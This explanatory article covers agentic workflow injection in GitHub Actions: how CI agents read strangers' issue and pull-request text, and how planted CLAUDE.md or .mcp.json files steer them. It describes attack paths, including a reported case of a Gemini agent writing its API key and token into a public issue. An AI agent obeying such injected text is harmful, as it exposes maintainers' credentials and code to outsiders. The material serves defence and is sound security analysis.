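# Agentic workflow injection in CI pipelines such as GitHub Actions

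## How a GitHub Actions workflow runs, and what an AI agent adds

GitHub is a website where software projects keep their code and where users report bugs and propose changes. Projects use its automation service, GitHub Actions, mainly for continuous integration (CI), which means building and testing each change automatically as it arrives. Many also use it to publish releases. More recently, projects have begun using it to run AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions based on the text they read, then carry out those actions with tools. These agents sort bug reports, review proposed changes and write fixes. They hold the project's credentials while they work, and much of the text they read comes from people the maintainers don't know. Agentic workflow injection is a flaw that lets text from such a person steer the agent, or the scripts that use its output,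 into misusing those credentials.

Most of the conditions for agentic workflow injection existed before AI agents. GitHub decided years ago which outsiders can trigger an automated run and which credentials that run receives, and the same rules apply when an agent is added to the pipeline.

### One run, from a stranger's issue to a label

Suppose the maintainers of a public repository (a project's files, together with its issues and proposed changes) want a label such as "bug" or "documentation" on every new issue. GitHub's introduction to Actions uses this task as an example, and OpenAI automates it in the public repository of Codex, its coding agent. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes a short, simplified version of OpenAI's workflow.

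A GitHub Actions workflow is "a program that starts automatically when a specific repository event occurs" (GitHub, 2023). A file in the repository's `.github/workflows/` directory defines the workflow and names the events that trigger it. The file is written in YAML, a plain-text format for configuration. For example, a workflow can run when a stranger with an ordinary GitHub account opens an issue, which has a title and a body. A new pull request, a comment, a schedule, a manual start by a maintainer or the end of another workflow can also trigger a run.

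A run consists of one or more jobs, and each job gets a runner. The runner is usually a virtual machine that GitHub supplies for the job and discards afterwards, though organisations can use their own machines. The job runs its steps in order. Each step either executes shell commands that the maintainers wrote into the file or calls an action, which is a reusable component that someone has published. OpenAI's labeler has two jobs. The `get-labels` job chooses the labels, and `apply-labels` attaches them to the issue.

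To choose labels, `get-labels` needs the text of the issue. GitHub supplies it in the event context, the data about the triggering event that a workflow can read. The workflow gets an item from the context with an expression, a placeholder written between `${{` and `}}`. For example, GitHub replaces `${{ github.event.issue.title }}` with the issue's title. Some of the event context is safe to rely on, such as the issue's number, which GitHub assigns, but the rest is text the stranger typed. GitHub's *Script injections* advises workflow authors to distrust fields with names ending in "title", "body", "message", "label" or "email", among others, and notes that even a branch name can contain surprising characters.

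The workflow then passes the labels from the `get-labels` job to the `apply-labels` job. The step that chooses the labels produces an output, a named value that later steps in the same job can read. Because `apply-labels` runs on its own runner, the workflow must also declare the value as an output of the whole `get-labels` job. `apply-labels` lists `get-labels` as a dependency, reads the value, and puts it in an environment variable. A short shell script splits the list and calls GitHub's command-line tool once for each label. Steps in the same job can also pass data through files, since they share a disk. Between runs, workflows pass data through artifacts (files that one workflow uploads and another downloads) and caches (files that GitHub keeps so that later runs go faster).

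None of these channels records who first wrote the text. The `apply-labels` job receives the list of labels as a string from an earlier job, and nothing shows that a stranger's issue helped shape it.

### What a job is allowed to do

The script in `apply-labels` gets permission to edit issues from the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which GitHub creates anew for every job. According to GitHub's documentation, the token works only for the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job ends, which on GitHub's own machines is after six hours at most. To limit chain reactions, events that a job triggers with its token, such as pushing code or opening an issue, do not start further workflows. Two events meant for starting workflows deliberately are exceptions, so a token with enough permission can still start a release workflow, for example.

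The token's permissions depend on the workflow. A maintainer can list what each job needs in a `permissions` block, and a labeler needs little more than the right to edit issues. Without the block, the repository's default applies, and that may include write access. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) describes a compromise of a Python project in which a workflow that anyone could start by commenting had no `permissions` block, so the intruder's commands ran with a token that could write to the repository. The omission is common. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) reports that zizmor, a scanner for workflow files, flagged excessive permissions in 102,235 repositories behind packages on PyPI, the public index of Python software. That number is an upper bound on how many an attacker could exploit, since the scanner checks only the YAML, which doesn't show whether a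 maintainer has set the repository's default to read-only.

Secrets, the other kind of credential, are values that maintainers store with GitHub and that a workflow can pass to its steps, such as keys to a cloud account, tokens for publishing a package, or passwords for outside services. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* notes that the `GITHUB_TOKEN` is short-lived and confined to one repository, while the secrets in CI pipelines are often long-lived and give access to other systems. A thief can use a stolen publishing token days later, from another machine, to attack everyone who installs the package.

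A runner starts without the project's files. Most workflows fetch them with `actions/checkout`, an action from GitHub that copies the repository into the runner's working directory. Checking out code doesn't execute it, but the next step may well do so, because build and test commands run scripts and load configuration files from that directory. It therefore matters whose version of the files `actions/checkout` fetches, and for pull requests this depends on the trigger.

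### Two triggers for the same pull request

A pull request is a proposal to change the code. Outsiders cannot write to the repository, so they make their own copy of it, called a fork, change the copy, and ask the maintainers to merge the result. CI is supposed to test the change before anyone merges it, so the project has to run code written by strangers.

GitHub treats the program as potentially hostile under `pull_request`, the ordinary trigger for this. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that a `pull_request` run takes even the workflow file from the proposed merge, so the contributor may have rewritten it. For pull requests from forks, GitHub therefore issues a read-only token, withholds the repository's secrets, and may require a maintainer to approve the run. Pull requests from a branch in the same repository normally do get secrets because their contributors can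 already write to the repository, according to RunsOn, a vendor of runners. Administrators of private repositories can also choose to send secrets to runs from forks.

GitHub (2021) acknowledged that the read-only token made it very hard to automate simple chores such as labelling or commenting on a contributor's pull request, so it added `pull_request_target`. This trigger uses the workflow file from the repository's default branch, and `actions/checkout` also fetches that branch unless the workflow names another version. Because no code from the fork runs by default, GitHub considers it safe to supply secrets and a token with write access.

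For a public repository, the arrangements come out as follows.

| What starts the run | Whose workflow file applies | Can the token write? | Repository secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a branch in the repository | The pull request's | Yes, if configured | Available |
| `pull_request`, from a fork | The pull request's | No | Withheld |
| `pull_request_target` | The default branch's | Yes, if configured | Available |
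| `issues` or `issue_comment` | The default branch's | Yes, if configured | Available |

`pull_request_target` stops being safe when a workflow author tells `actions/checkout` to fetch the fork's code and a later step runs it. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". It has caused a string of compromises, and it is an easy mistake to make because the author usually just wants to run tests that need a password. The last row of the table gets less attention. An issue involves no fork, and any account can open one in most public repositories, yet the workflow it starts has access to secrets. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) quotes two security developers at the Python Software Foundation, who say the risky triggers "let a stranger on the internet start a workflow" that may have access to secrets.

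An AI reviewer has to call a model, usually on the provider's servers, which requires an API key that the maintainers store as a secret. It also needs a token with write access to post its review. A pull request from a fork gets neither under `pull_request`, so the reviewer fails for the contributors whose work the maintainers know least about. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *GitInject*, a study that ran attacks on AI workflows in real but disposable repositories. Google's published workflow for its Gemini agent used `pull_request`, and they had to change it to `pull_request_target` before the agent could receive its key for a fork's pull request. Their Gemini results therefore describe a modified workflow, though a maintainer who wanted to review outside contributions might well make the same change. The alternative is for a maintainer to approve each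 run by hand, but then the review is no longer automatic.

GitHub tightened this part of the platform during 2026. In June, GitHub (2026) announced that `actions/checkout` would refuse to fetch a fork's pull-request code under `pull_request_target` unless the workflow explicitly opts in. The change arrived with version 7, and Socket, a software-security company, reported that GitHub planned to extend it to all supported older versions in July. It does not cover workflows triggered by comments, or code that a script downloads by other means. Also in June, GitHub stopped runs that outsiders can start from writing to the default branch's cache, where a trusted workflow could later pick up what they had left (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). The broadest measure is a default rule that blocks `pull_request_target` in public repositories unless a policy allows it. GitHub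 postponed enforcement from 2 November to 2 December 2026 and scheduled two two-hour trial periods in between (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026).

These measures mostly address code from strangers and do less about the text strangers write. An agent can read a pull request's title and description without anyone checking out the fork, and the new default rule doesn't cover issues and comments. A maintainer who depends on automatic review of outside contributions can also allow the blocked trigger again.

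### When text turns into a command

Words were a hazard in workflows before agents arrived. Consider a step that writes the title of each new issue to the log:

```yaml
run: echo "New issue: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"
```

For an issue titled *Crash on startup*, the runner executes an `echo` command that prints "New issue: Crash on startup". GitHub replaces the expression with the title verbatim before starting the shell, so the shell can't distinguish the maintainer's text from the issue's. If the title contains a double quotation mark, the mark ends the quoted text early, and the shell may treat what follows as a new command, which is called script injection. GitHub Security Lab uses a very similar example, a script that checks whether an issue's title has the right format. In GitHub's own demonstration, the crafted title makes the runner list its files, but any other command would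 have run with the same access.

The pattern is widespread. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* found 21,166 repositories with a workflow that inserts expressions in this unsafe way, and 7,025 with triggers that the scanner flags as dangerous. As with the earlier figures, these counts are upper bounds. Unsafe expression insertion also accounted for 27 of the 49 security advisories on actions in GitHub's database at the time.

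Script injection has a reliable fix. The workflow's author puts the title into an environment variable and has the script refer to the variable by name. The shell then parses the command before it fills in the value, so a quotation mark in the title stays an ordinary character. OpenAI's labeler passes its list of labels to the script this way. A maintainer who follows this rule everywhere can be confident that no title will become a command by this route.

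### Agents on the runner

In OpenAI's workflow, an AI agent chooses the labels. One step calls Codex Action, which runs Codex on the runner, and gives it a prompt containing a short instruction to choose labels, followed by the issue's title and body, then a request to answer in a fixed format. Codex's final message becomes the step's output, which the workflow passes to `apply-labels` as described above. The workflow also specifies which GitHub users may start the agent. Here it allows everyone, as a labeler for public issues more or less has to.

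Wang and colleagues call this kind of component an agentic action, and a workflow that uses one an agentic workflow. They also count workflows that start an agent from the command line, since the effect is the same. Besides Codex Action, the best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code Action and Google's action for Gemini CLI. These actions usually sort issues, review pull requests, change code, investigate failed tests and help with releases.

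According to Microsoft's security researchers, Claude Code Action interprets the event, fetches the text of the issue or pull request, builds the prompt, connects the tools, and maintains a comment that shows progress. It then hands over to Anthropic's general software for running agents. When the model outputs a request to read a file, run a shell command or call GitHub's API, this software carries out the request if the settings allow it and returns the result. The cycle repeats until the task is finished. A conventional workflow follows the steps its developers wrote, in the order they specified, whereas in this workflow they set a task and the permitted tools, and the sequence of actions depends on what the model reads along the way.

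Not everything on sale as AI automation works like this. Of 1,033 supposedly AI-assisted actions that Wang and colleagues examined, they classed 160 as agentic. Another 572 used a language model only to produce text, and 301 turned out to involve no language model at all. (The classification relied on each action's published description, which the researchers had a model help them interpret, so the boundaries are somewhat soft.)

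Agentic actions have spread quickly. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to the Gemini CLI action. These figures show how common the tools are, but they are a poor measure of how many agents a stranger can reach, because some of the files may be dormant and many may respond only to a project's own members. Wang and colleagues collected a smaller set of 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories by looking for files that call any of the actions in their catalogue. The two searches used different methods, and neither is a complete count.

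### Why a model cannot simply be told which text is data

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions inside content that a model is supposed to process, hoping the model will follow them. A model asked to summarise a document, for example, might instead follow an instruction contained in the document. The form that matters in CI is *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker's text reaches the model through a web page, an email or a GitHub issue that somebody else has asked the model to read.

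This attack resembles script injection, but it has no dependable equivalent of the script injection remedy, which is to put the stranger's text in an environment variable. A language model receives the maintainers' instructions, the issue and the contents of any files the agent has opened as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about the problem at length, as saying that models are "unable to reliably distinguish the importance of instructions based on where they came from".

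Developers mark off the parts of a prompt and train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than text from elsewhere. The training has some effect, but it doesn't make models resist injected instructions reliably. Isbarov and colleagues observe that the leading models increasingly resist instructions in the body of a pull request, whereas InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark they cite, found that agents built on GPT-4 complied with 24 percent of injected instructions. This resistance is a learned tendency, and a test can establish only how often a model resisted the attempts in that test. The shell's treatment of a variable, by contrast, follows from the rules of its language and holds for every possible title, however carefully an attacker words it.

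Another difficulty, which better training might not remove, is that the agent is supposed to let the stranger's text affect what it does. A labeler that ignored the issue would be useless, and a reviewer has to consider the contributor's explanation. That explanation often contains legitimate requests, such as "please look at the error handling in particular". Telling these apart from improper requests requires judging what they mean, and the model that makes this judgement is the one under attack.

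### The lethal trifecta in a CI job

The damage from a successful injection depends on what the agent can reach. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent that lacks any one of them may still misbehave, but the attacker cannot complete the theft.

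In a CI job, the private data is mostly credentials: the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, the model provider's API key, and any cloud or publishing credentials that the workflow has passed to the job. If the repository is private, its source code is private data too. The untrusted content is the issue, comment or pull request that started the run. It can also include the changed files, comments in third-party code, and web pages that the agent opens.

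An agent in a CI workflow often has to send information out to do its job. A reviewing agent posts comments, which anyone can read on a public repository. Depending on the configuration, information can also leave through shell commands with network access, tools that fetch web pages, and the run's log. A company that builds an assistant for its own staff might decide that the assistant doesn't need to contact outsiders, but a maintainer whose agent exists to answer outsiders can less easily make that choice.

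Willison's three parts concern theft, but an agent with write access can do harm without stealing anything. It might approve a pull request that contains a back door, or alter the files from which the project builds its releases, exposing everyone who installs the software. Microsoft recommends a rule for AI workflows that also covers this kind of harm, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. An AI reviewer that reads strangers' pull requests and holds a powerful token therefore breaks the rule if it can merge or edit code, even if it cannot send data to the attacker.

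## What agentic workflow injection is

In December 2025 Aikido Security, a company that sells code-scanning tools, reported that working pipelines already contained this combination of untrusted text and powerful credentials. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, 2025) described a sequence that recurred in workflows on GitHub and on GitLab, a rival platform with its own CI service. A workflow copies text from an issue, a pull request or a commit message into a prompt. The agent mistakes part of that text for instructions and follows them using its tools. Because the tools run with the project's credentials, an outsider can obtain those credentials or change things in the repository.

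Daelman lists four affected tools: Gemini CLI, Claude Code Action, Codex Action and GitHub's AI Inference action. Some are more exposed than others. By default, Claude Code and Codex run only for users with write access to the repository, so a stranger can trigger them only if a maintainer turns off that check. AI Inference sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, so it is barely an agent, but a maintainer can connect it to a set of GitHub tools.

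Daelman describes one attack in detail, on the workflow that sorted issues in Google's Gemini CLI repository. Aikido tested it on a private fork with test credentials. The workflow passed the issue's title and body through environment variables, which is the right protection against script injection, but then put those variables into the prompt. Google had also limited the agent's shell to four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Aikido's researchers submitted an issue that contained instructions, and the agent used the editing command it was allowed to use to write its API key and `GITHUB_TOKEN` into the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. Google fixed the workflow within four days of hearing about the attack.

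Daelman also claims that the flaw affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but does not name them. Daelman adds that only some of the workflows Aikido found have a confirmed route to exploitation, and that some can be triggered only by a project's collaborators. The claim may therefore mean little more than that these companies have workflows of this type, and Aikido sells a product that looks for them. The Gemini test is better evidence, although it covers only one workflow.

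### Four conditions

Wang and colleagues introduced the term agentic workflow injection (AWI) in May 2026. They define it as a flaw by which untrusted event context enters a prompt, or anything else that an agent takes in, and then influences the agent or later steps "under the workflow's authority". Their rules for deciding whether a particular workflow is vulnerable add a requirement about access. Put together, this gives four conditions:

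1. An outsider controls some of the text that the workflow picks up.
2. That text reaches the input of an agent or model.
3. The agent, or a later step that uses its answer, has the authority to do something the outsider cannot.
4. No effective guard keeps the outsider from setting this off.

The outsider can be a stranger or a contributor with few privileges. Either can open issues, submit pull requests or comment, but cannot change the workflow files or the repository's settings, protected branches or secrets. The outsider's text is usually a title, body or comment, but it can also be a branch name or commit message. Some workflows paste the entire event record into the prompt, including every field.

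An agent can take input from more than the prompt written in the YAML file. Wang and colleagues also count prompt files, command-line arguments, environment variables and files in the working directory. The agent may also fetch a stranger's text itself. Daelman reports that once a maintainer had switched off Claude Code's access check, Aikido could almost always extract a privileged token, even when the workflow put none of the stranger's text into the prompt and Claude looked it up with its own tools. This raises doubts about a suggestion from Wang and colleagues that a public workflow pass the agent only the issue's number and let it retrieve the text through restricted commands. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions, but the model still reads them.

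Wang and colleagues treat sandboxes and tool restrictions as part of how the maintainer has configured the agent's authority. Without ever breaking out of a sandbox, their attacker gets the agent to do something that its settings allow but that the attacker should not have been able to request, as when the Gemini agent edited an issue.

A guard has to work outside the model. It may be a list of permitted users, a check on the author's relationship to the project, a label that only maintainers apply, or a maintainer's approval. A list that admits everyone doesn't count as a guard. Wang and colleagues also don't count a prompt instruction telling the model to ignore injected instructions, because the model under attack has to interpret it along with everything else.

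"Influences" is the loosest word in the definition, because a labeler is supposed to let the issue influence its answer. A public labeler can therefore meet all four conditions even if nobody could do much harm through it. AWI is best understood as an open path from an outsider to some authority. Each workflow has to be assessed separately for how often the model would do what an attacker wants and how much damage would result.

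In their threat model, Wang and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised GitHub, the runners, the model provider or a maintainer's account. They exclude script injection that involves no language model, tampering with artifacts or caches, sandbox escapes, and bugs in an action's own code. Attackers can combine agentic workflow injection with these excluded methods, as in Clinejection, where an injected issue made cache poisoning possible.

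### From an issue's title to a label

Agentic workflow injection (AWI) takes two forms. In Prompt-to-Agent (P2A), untrusted text from an outsider influences how the agent uses its tools. In Prompt-to-Script (P2S), the text influences the model's output, and a later script acts on that output. Wang and colleagues illustrate both with OpenAI's issue labeler in the Codex repository.

Suppose a stranger opens an issue there. The workflow lets anyone start Codex, and the prompt contains the issue's title and body. If Codex treats a sentence in the issue as an instruction and uses a tool to carry it out, the result is P2A. Codex would be acting on the `get-labels` job's runner, where Codex Action also has an OpenAI API key.

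Now suppose that Codex answers without using any tools. The workflow passes its final message as a job output to `apply-labels`, whose script adds each label in the message to the issue. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues print, no step checks the answer against a list of allowed labels. If the wording of the issue leads Codex to return a particular label, the script will try to apply it. This is P2S, and it can happen even when the script works as written.

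### How serious is a wrong label?

In this workflow, the P2S route can do little damage. The script takes the GitHub-assigned issue number from the event context, so an attacker can change labels only on the issue that started the run. The script also puts each label in a quoted variable, so the shell won't execute it. An attacker could make a trivial complaint look urgent, or perhaps help bury a report, but a maintainer who noticed could correct the label in seconds.

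A label is more useful to an attacker if another workflow treats it as permission. Wang and colleagues include maintainers' labels among the guards they accept as effective, but a project that relies on one while also running an automatic labeler may be letting outsiders obtain it. GitHub's rule that events caused by the `GITHUB_TOKEN` do not start most workflows helps somewhat, because adding the label would not start the other workflow. However, if something else, such as a new comment, starts that workflow and it then checks the issue's labels, it will find the label.

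The P2A route is harder to assess. According to Daelman, Codex Action is vulnerable only if a maintainer has loosened two settings: the list of permitted users and the "safety strategy", which by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner. OpenAI's labeler admits every user, but the simplified workflow shows no change to the safety strategy, so it would not be vulnerable by Daelman's criterion. Wang and colleagues count it because a stranger's text reaches an agent that has tools. They trace the path but describe no theft through it, and they record OpenAI's response as "acknowledged", which they distinguish from "accepted" and "fixed". The labeler therefore shows clearly how AWI works but is weak evidence of how dangerous it can be.

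Small differences in the later script can greatly change the outcome. Google's published example for its Gemini action labeled several issues in one run, and the model returned each issue's number and labels. The workflow validated the labels but did not check that each number belonged to an issue under review. One malicious issue could change the labels on a different issue or on a pull request. Wang and colleagues found that more than 100 workflows had adopted this example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after they reported the problem.

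GitHub's own starter template for summarising new issues had a much worse flaw. It sent each issue to the AI Inference action and inserted the model's summary directly into a shell command. A quotation mark in the summary could therefore cause script injection, and the injected script could use a token with write access to issues. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by putting the summary in an environment variable. Wang and colleagues still found 93 workflows that used the old version.

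All three workflows are cases of P2S, although the worst result is a wrong label in one and arbitrary commands in another. The category describes how an injection reaches a script, so a maintainer has to read the last script to learn what harm it could do. The word "agentic" can also mislead. The model in GitHub's template only writes text, yet the AI Inference action accounts for almost four-fifths of the 496 vulnerable workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed with their scanner, TaintAWI.

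### Similar attacks that need no agent

On 1 September 2026, somebody posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, with a shell command hidden in each. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's report of findings by Radware, a security company. The 83 known posts appeared within 45 minutes. The targets included Homebrew's repository of Mac applications, the security scanner Trivy and GitHub's own documentation. The commands were inside HTML comments, which GitHub leaves out when it displays a page. A maintainer reading the issue in a browser would have seen nothing unusual, but a workflow receives the raw text, including the hidden command.

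The campaign that Radware's researchers came across while studying prompt injection was ordinary script injection. It resembles AWI in that an outsider writes text that an automated workflow picks up, with the aim of collecting credentials from the runner. But the text contained shell commands, which could run only where a workflow inserted the text of a post directly into a script, so removing every AI agent from the 61 repositories would have made no difference.

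The number of repositories is also a poor measure of the damage. Radware found evidence in the logs that the command had run in two cases, but could not establish whether the attacker gained write access or changed any code. The posts came from 74 accounts, many with a history of genuine development work, which led the researchers to think that the attacker had taken the accounts over. The attacker did not use any special access those accounts might have had, and a newly created account could have posted the same text.

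The campaigns of October and November 2026 relied entirely on stolen access. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* describes a tool that takes a stolen token, finds every repository the token can open and adds a workflow to each. The workflow prints the repository's secrets into its log, disguised so that GitHub's masking does not recognise them. The tool then downloads the log and deletes the run. Wiz, a cloud-security company, recovered more than 13,500 branches that the tool had planted from over 850 compromised accounts. Socket counted more than 500 accounts that had committed credential-stealing workflows since 7 October, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026).

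The November campaign, which Aikido named wfx-loot, used stolen tokens, although its pull requests made it look at first more like an attack from outside. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) gives Aikido's count of 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories that received a pull request. The attacker's code ran in more than 1,800 of those repositories. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives slightly higher figures for the attack, which was still going on at the time. The text of the pull requests was harmless. According to StepSecurity, another security company, the attacker could learn from opening one whether a stolen token could write to the repository. If it could, the attacker pushed a script that ran in the project's own workflows. StepSecurity traced some of the tokens to an app that connects GitHub accounts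 to Fly.io, a hosting company.

That campaign involved language models only in that its script also collected tokens for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI tools. The attacker did not need to persuade an agent to misuse its authority, because the stolen token already gave enough access. For the same reason, the guards that stop AWI would not have helped. A check that admits only people with write access, for example, also admits anyone who holds one of their tokens. Stolen access calls for other remedies, such as revoking tokens or holding suspicious runs for approval. GitHub has held suspicious runs in public repositories since 28 July 2026. According to Wiz, this blocked Gheist there but not in private repositories, and it evidently did not stop every wfx-loot run in public ones.

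### Two cases on the border

Sometimes a stranger files a bug report, and a maintainer finds it plausible and assigns it to an agent to fix. The stranger's text then reaches an agent that may be able to change code. The published definition covers this case because it depends only on where the text came from and what it influences. Wang and colleagues' rules for identifying vulnerable workflows would exclude it, because they count a guard as effective when it prevents the attacker from starting the agent, and here the maintainer starts it.

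The broader reading is better. A maintainer who approves a run judges only the text they can see, and the September campaign shows how easily an issue can contain hidden text. Even when all the text is visible, few people read a long bug report looking for instructions to an agent. Approval still helps considerably, because it prevents an attacker from triggering hundreds of runs in an hour and puts a person between the stranger and the agent. This makes an attack less likely but leaves the attack path open. The default settings of Claude Code Action and Codex Action leave the same path open, because they check who started the agent, who may not be the person who wrote the text.

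In the other borderline case, an attacker's message reaches the agent through a test log. A contributor submits a pull request containing a test written to fail and print a chosen message. CI runs the test under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, where GitHub's precautions keep secrets out of reach. A second workflow with more privileges then starts an agent to find out why the test failed, and the agent reads the message in the log. *GitInject*, by Isbarov and colleagues, includes an attack through logs.

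Read strictly, the definition excludes an attack through a log, because the message in the log is not part of the event context. The message is created only when the runner executes the contributor's code. TaintAWI starts its search from fields of the event context, so it would probably miss such a path. But Wang and colleagues list logs, diffs and the outputs of earlier steps among the things an agent commonly reads, and they warn that untrusted repository content can reach the agent this way. Their reasoning depends on an outsider choosing the words and the agent having authority the outsider lacks, not on the field in which GitHub stored the text, so an attack through a log also belongs under AWI.

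### A new class, or prompt injection in a new place?

Daelman calls PromptPwnd both "a new class of vulnerabilities" and "a new variant of supply-chain risk". Wang and colleagues argue more carefully that AWI is new. They place it where prompt injection and script injection overlap, and argue that neither fully covers it. Script injection requires text that an interpreter will accept as code, but AWI needs only "semantic influence", which means the text affects the model through its meaning. Researchers have usually studied prompt injection against chatbots and applications built on language models, whereas AWI targets an agent inside a CI workflow.

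Neither argument establishes a new class. Semantic influence separates every kind of prompt injection from script injection, in a workflow or anywhere else. Saying that the target is now a CI agent only identifies a new setting for prompt injection, which is what a sceptic would claim. The paper's survey of earlier research includes studies of injected prompts that ended up as database queries, program code and calls to other tools. P2S has the same structure, with a workflow's script at the end of the chain. GitHub's summary template doesn't fit the claim about semantics, because the attack on it needed a quotation mark in the right place and GitHub fixed it with the standard remedy for script injection.

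The CI setting does make a practical difference, though. An issue's text may pass through a prompt, a model's answer, a job output and an environment variable before a script acts on it. Someone looking for the flaw has to follow all of these, as well as the trigger and the token's permissions, and a check designed for chatbots covers none of them. Familiar precautions can also give false confidence. The Gemini workflow handled the issue's text the way GitHub recommends for shell scripts, but the agent still leaked its credentials.

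The separate name also draws attention to problems that a workflow's maintainer can fix. A maintainer cannot make a language model immune to injected instructions, but can restrict who may start an agent, remove a token it doesn't need, or check the agent's answer against a list of permitted labels before a script uses it. AWI is therefore best regarded as indirect prompt injection in a new setting, and the term is useful for describing the workflow mistakes that let the injection do harm.

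Correcting those mistakes will not stop a stranger's text from influencing the model. In GitHub's repaired template, text in a summary can no longer run as a shell command, so Wang and colleagues reasonably call the template patched. But a stranger can still write an issue that leads the model to produce a false summary, which the workflow will post as a comment in the project's repository.

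## Text the agent reads and files it obeys

A false summary of that kind begins with text that the workflow gives the model to work on, such as an issue body, pull-request description, comment or diff. The maintainers' prompt sets the task, but a stranger can write this text. Coding agents also load files of standing instructions from a project's owners. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Codex reads AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. An outsider who can supply one of these files has much more influence over the agent than one who can only write an issue, because the agent treats the outsider's text as the owners' instructions.

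Anthropic suggests filling a CLAUDE.md with build commands, coding conventions and rules the agent should always follow. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), an agent that finds an AGENTS.md in the project directory automatically adds its content to the prompt when a session starts and keeps it there throughout. Claude Code Action also instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, according to Isbarov and colleagues.

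These files work only by influencing the model. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and keeps hard limits, such as forbidden commands, in separate settings. The harness, the software that loads the model's instructions and runs its tool calls, enforces those settings whatever the model decides. A planted CLAUDE.md therefore can't give an agent a tool that the settings deny, but it can change how the agent uses the tools it has and what it writes in a review.

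### From a fork to the agent's instructions

In config-file injection, a pull request adds or changes a file that the harness loads as trusted instructions. Suppose a project has Claude review every pull request through the ordinary `pull_request` trigger.

1. A contributor adds a CLAUDE.md to a fork, next to an ordinary-looking code change, and opens a pull request.
2. GitHub creates a merge branch, which contains the project as it would look if a maintainer accepted the change.
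3. The workflow starts, and `actions/checkout` copies the merge branch to the runner. The contributor's CLAUDE.md is now in the working directory, although nobody has merged it.
4. Claude Code starts in that directory, finds the file and loads it as the project's instructions before processing any of the pull request.
5. The agent reviews the contributor's code under the contributor's rules.

The third step is useful in CI. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains that `actions/checkout` fetches the merge branch by default so that tests run against the merged result.

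GitHub designed the trigger to keep hostile code contained, but it doesn't prevent this attack because the harness loads CLAUDE.md as text, without running any code from the fork. Isbarov and colleagues argue that the agent is now the privileged party on the runner, and that an outsider can steer it with plain language in the pull request's branch.

Their argument is stronger for the agent's judgment than for its credentials, because a run triggered from a fork normally doesn't even have the key for calling the model. Isbarov and colleagues ran the Claude and Codex workflows under `pull_request` and don't explain how those runs got the model provider's key when an outsider opened the pull request. They ran the Gemini workflow under `pull_request_target`, where a planted file is present only if the workflow's author has set it to check out the contributor's version.

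A maintainer's own comment can give an attacker a clearer route to the secrets. *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), by the security company Tenable, describes what happened when a maintainer called Claude on a stranger's pull request. The comment started a run that had access to secrets. The check for write access passed because a maintainer had written the comment, and the action itself checked out the stranger's branch. Tenable had planted a `.mcp.json` file there, which lists MCP servers, helper programs that give an agent extra tools. Claude Code Action approved every server on the list automatically, so the harness would start any program the contributor named, with the workflow's secrets in reach, without the model choosing to run it.

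Tenable reported the flaw on 12 February 2026. A triage bot first classed it as a configuration issue, but Anthropic reopened the report a day later, and by 24 March it had rated the flaw as medium severity and released a fix. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, the action now restores `.mcp.json` and the `.claude/` directory from the pull request's base branch before Claude Code starts. NIST lists the fixed version as 1.0.74, while Tenable lists it as 1.0.78. NIST's entry does not mention CLAUDE.md, which usually sits outside `.claude/`, so it does not establish whether the action also restores that file.

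Developers disagree about whether such a file deserves trust. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes Anthropic's reply to a similar report about Claude Code on a developer's own computer. Anthropic considered the behaviour correct, because a developer who trusts a folder also trusts the configuration in any branch checked out there later. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a more restrictive harness for coding agents, classes AGENTS.md as untrusted, along with READMEs and comments in source code. Anthropic's position is defensible when a developer chooses which branches to open, but in an automatic review the agent starts before anyone has looked at the branch or decided to trust it.

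Monitoring a single file name for changes can miss the attack. Claude Code also loads a CLAUDE.md from a subdirectory once it opens a file there, follows references from one instruction file to another, and since version 2.1.277 can read AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. Isbarov and colleagues name Gemini CLI's custom commands and Claude Code Action's custom tools as other possible routes for the attack, but tested neither. The provider decides which files the agent treats as instructions, and the list has been growing.

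A planted CLAUDE.md counts as agentic workflow injection for the same reason as an attack through a test log, although Wang and colleagues base their definition of the term on the event context and the planted file arrives with the checked-out files instead.

### Eleven attacks in temporary repositories

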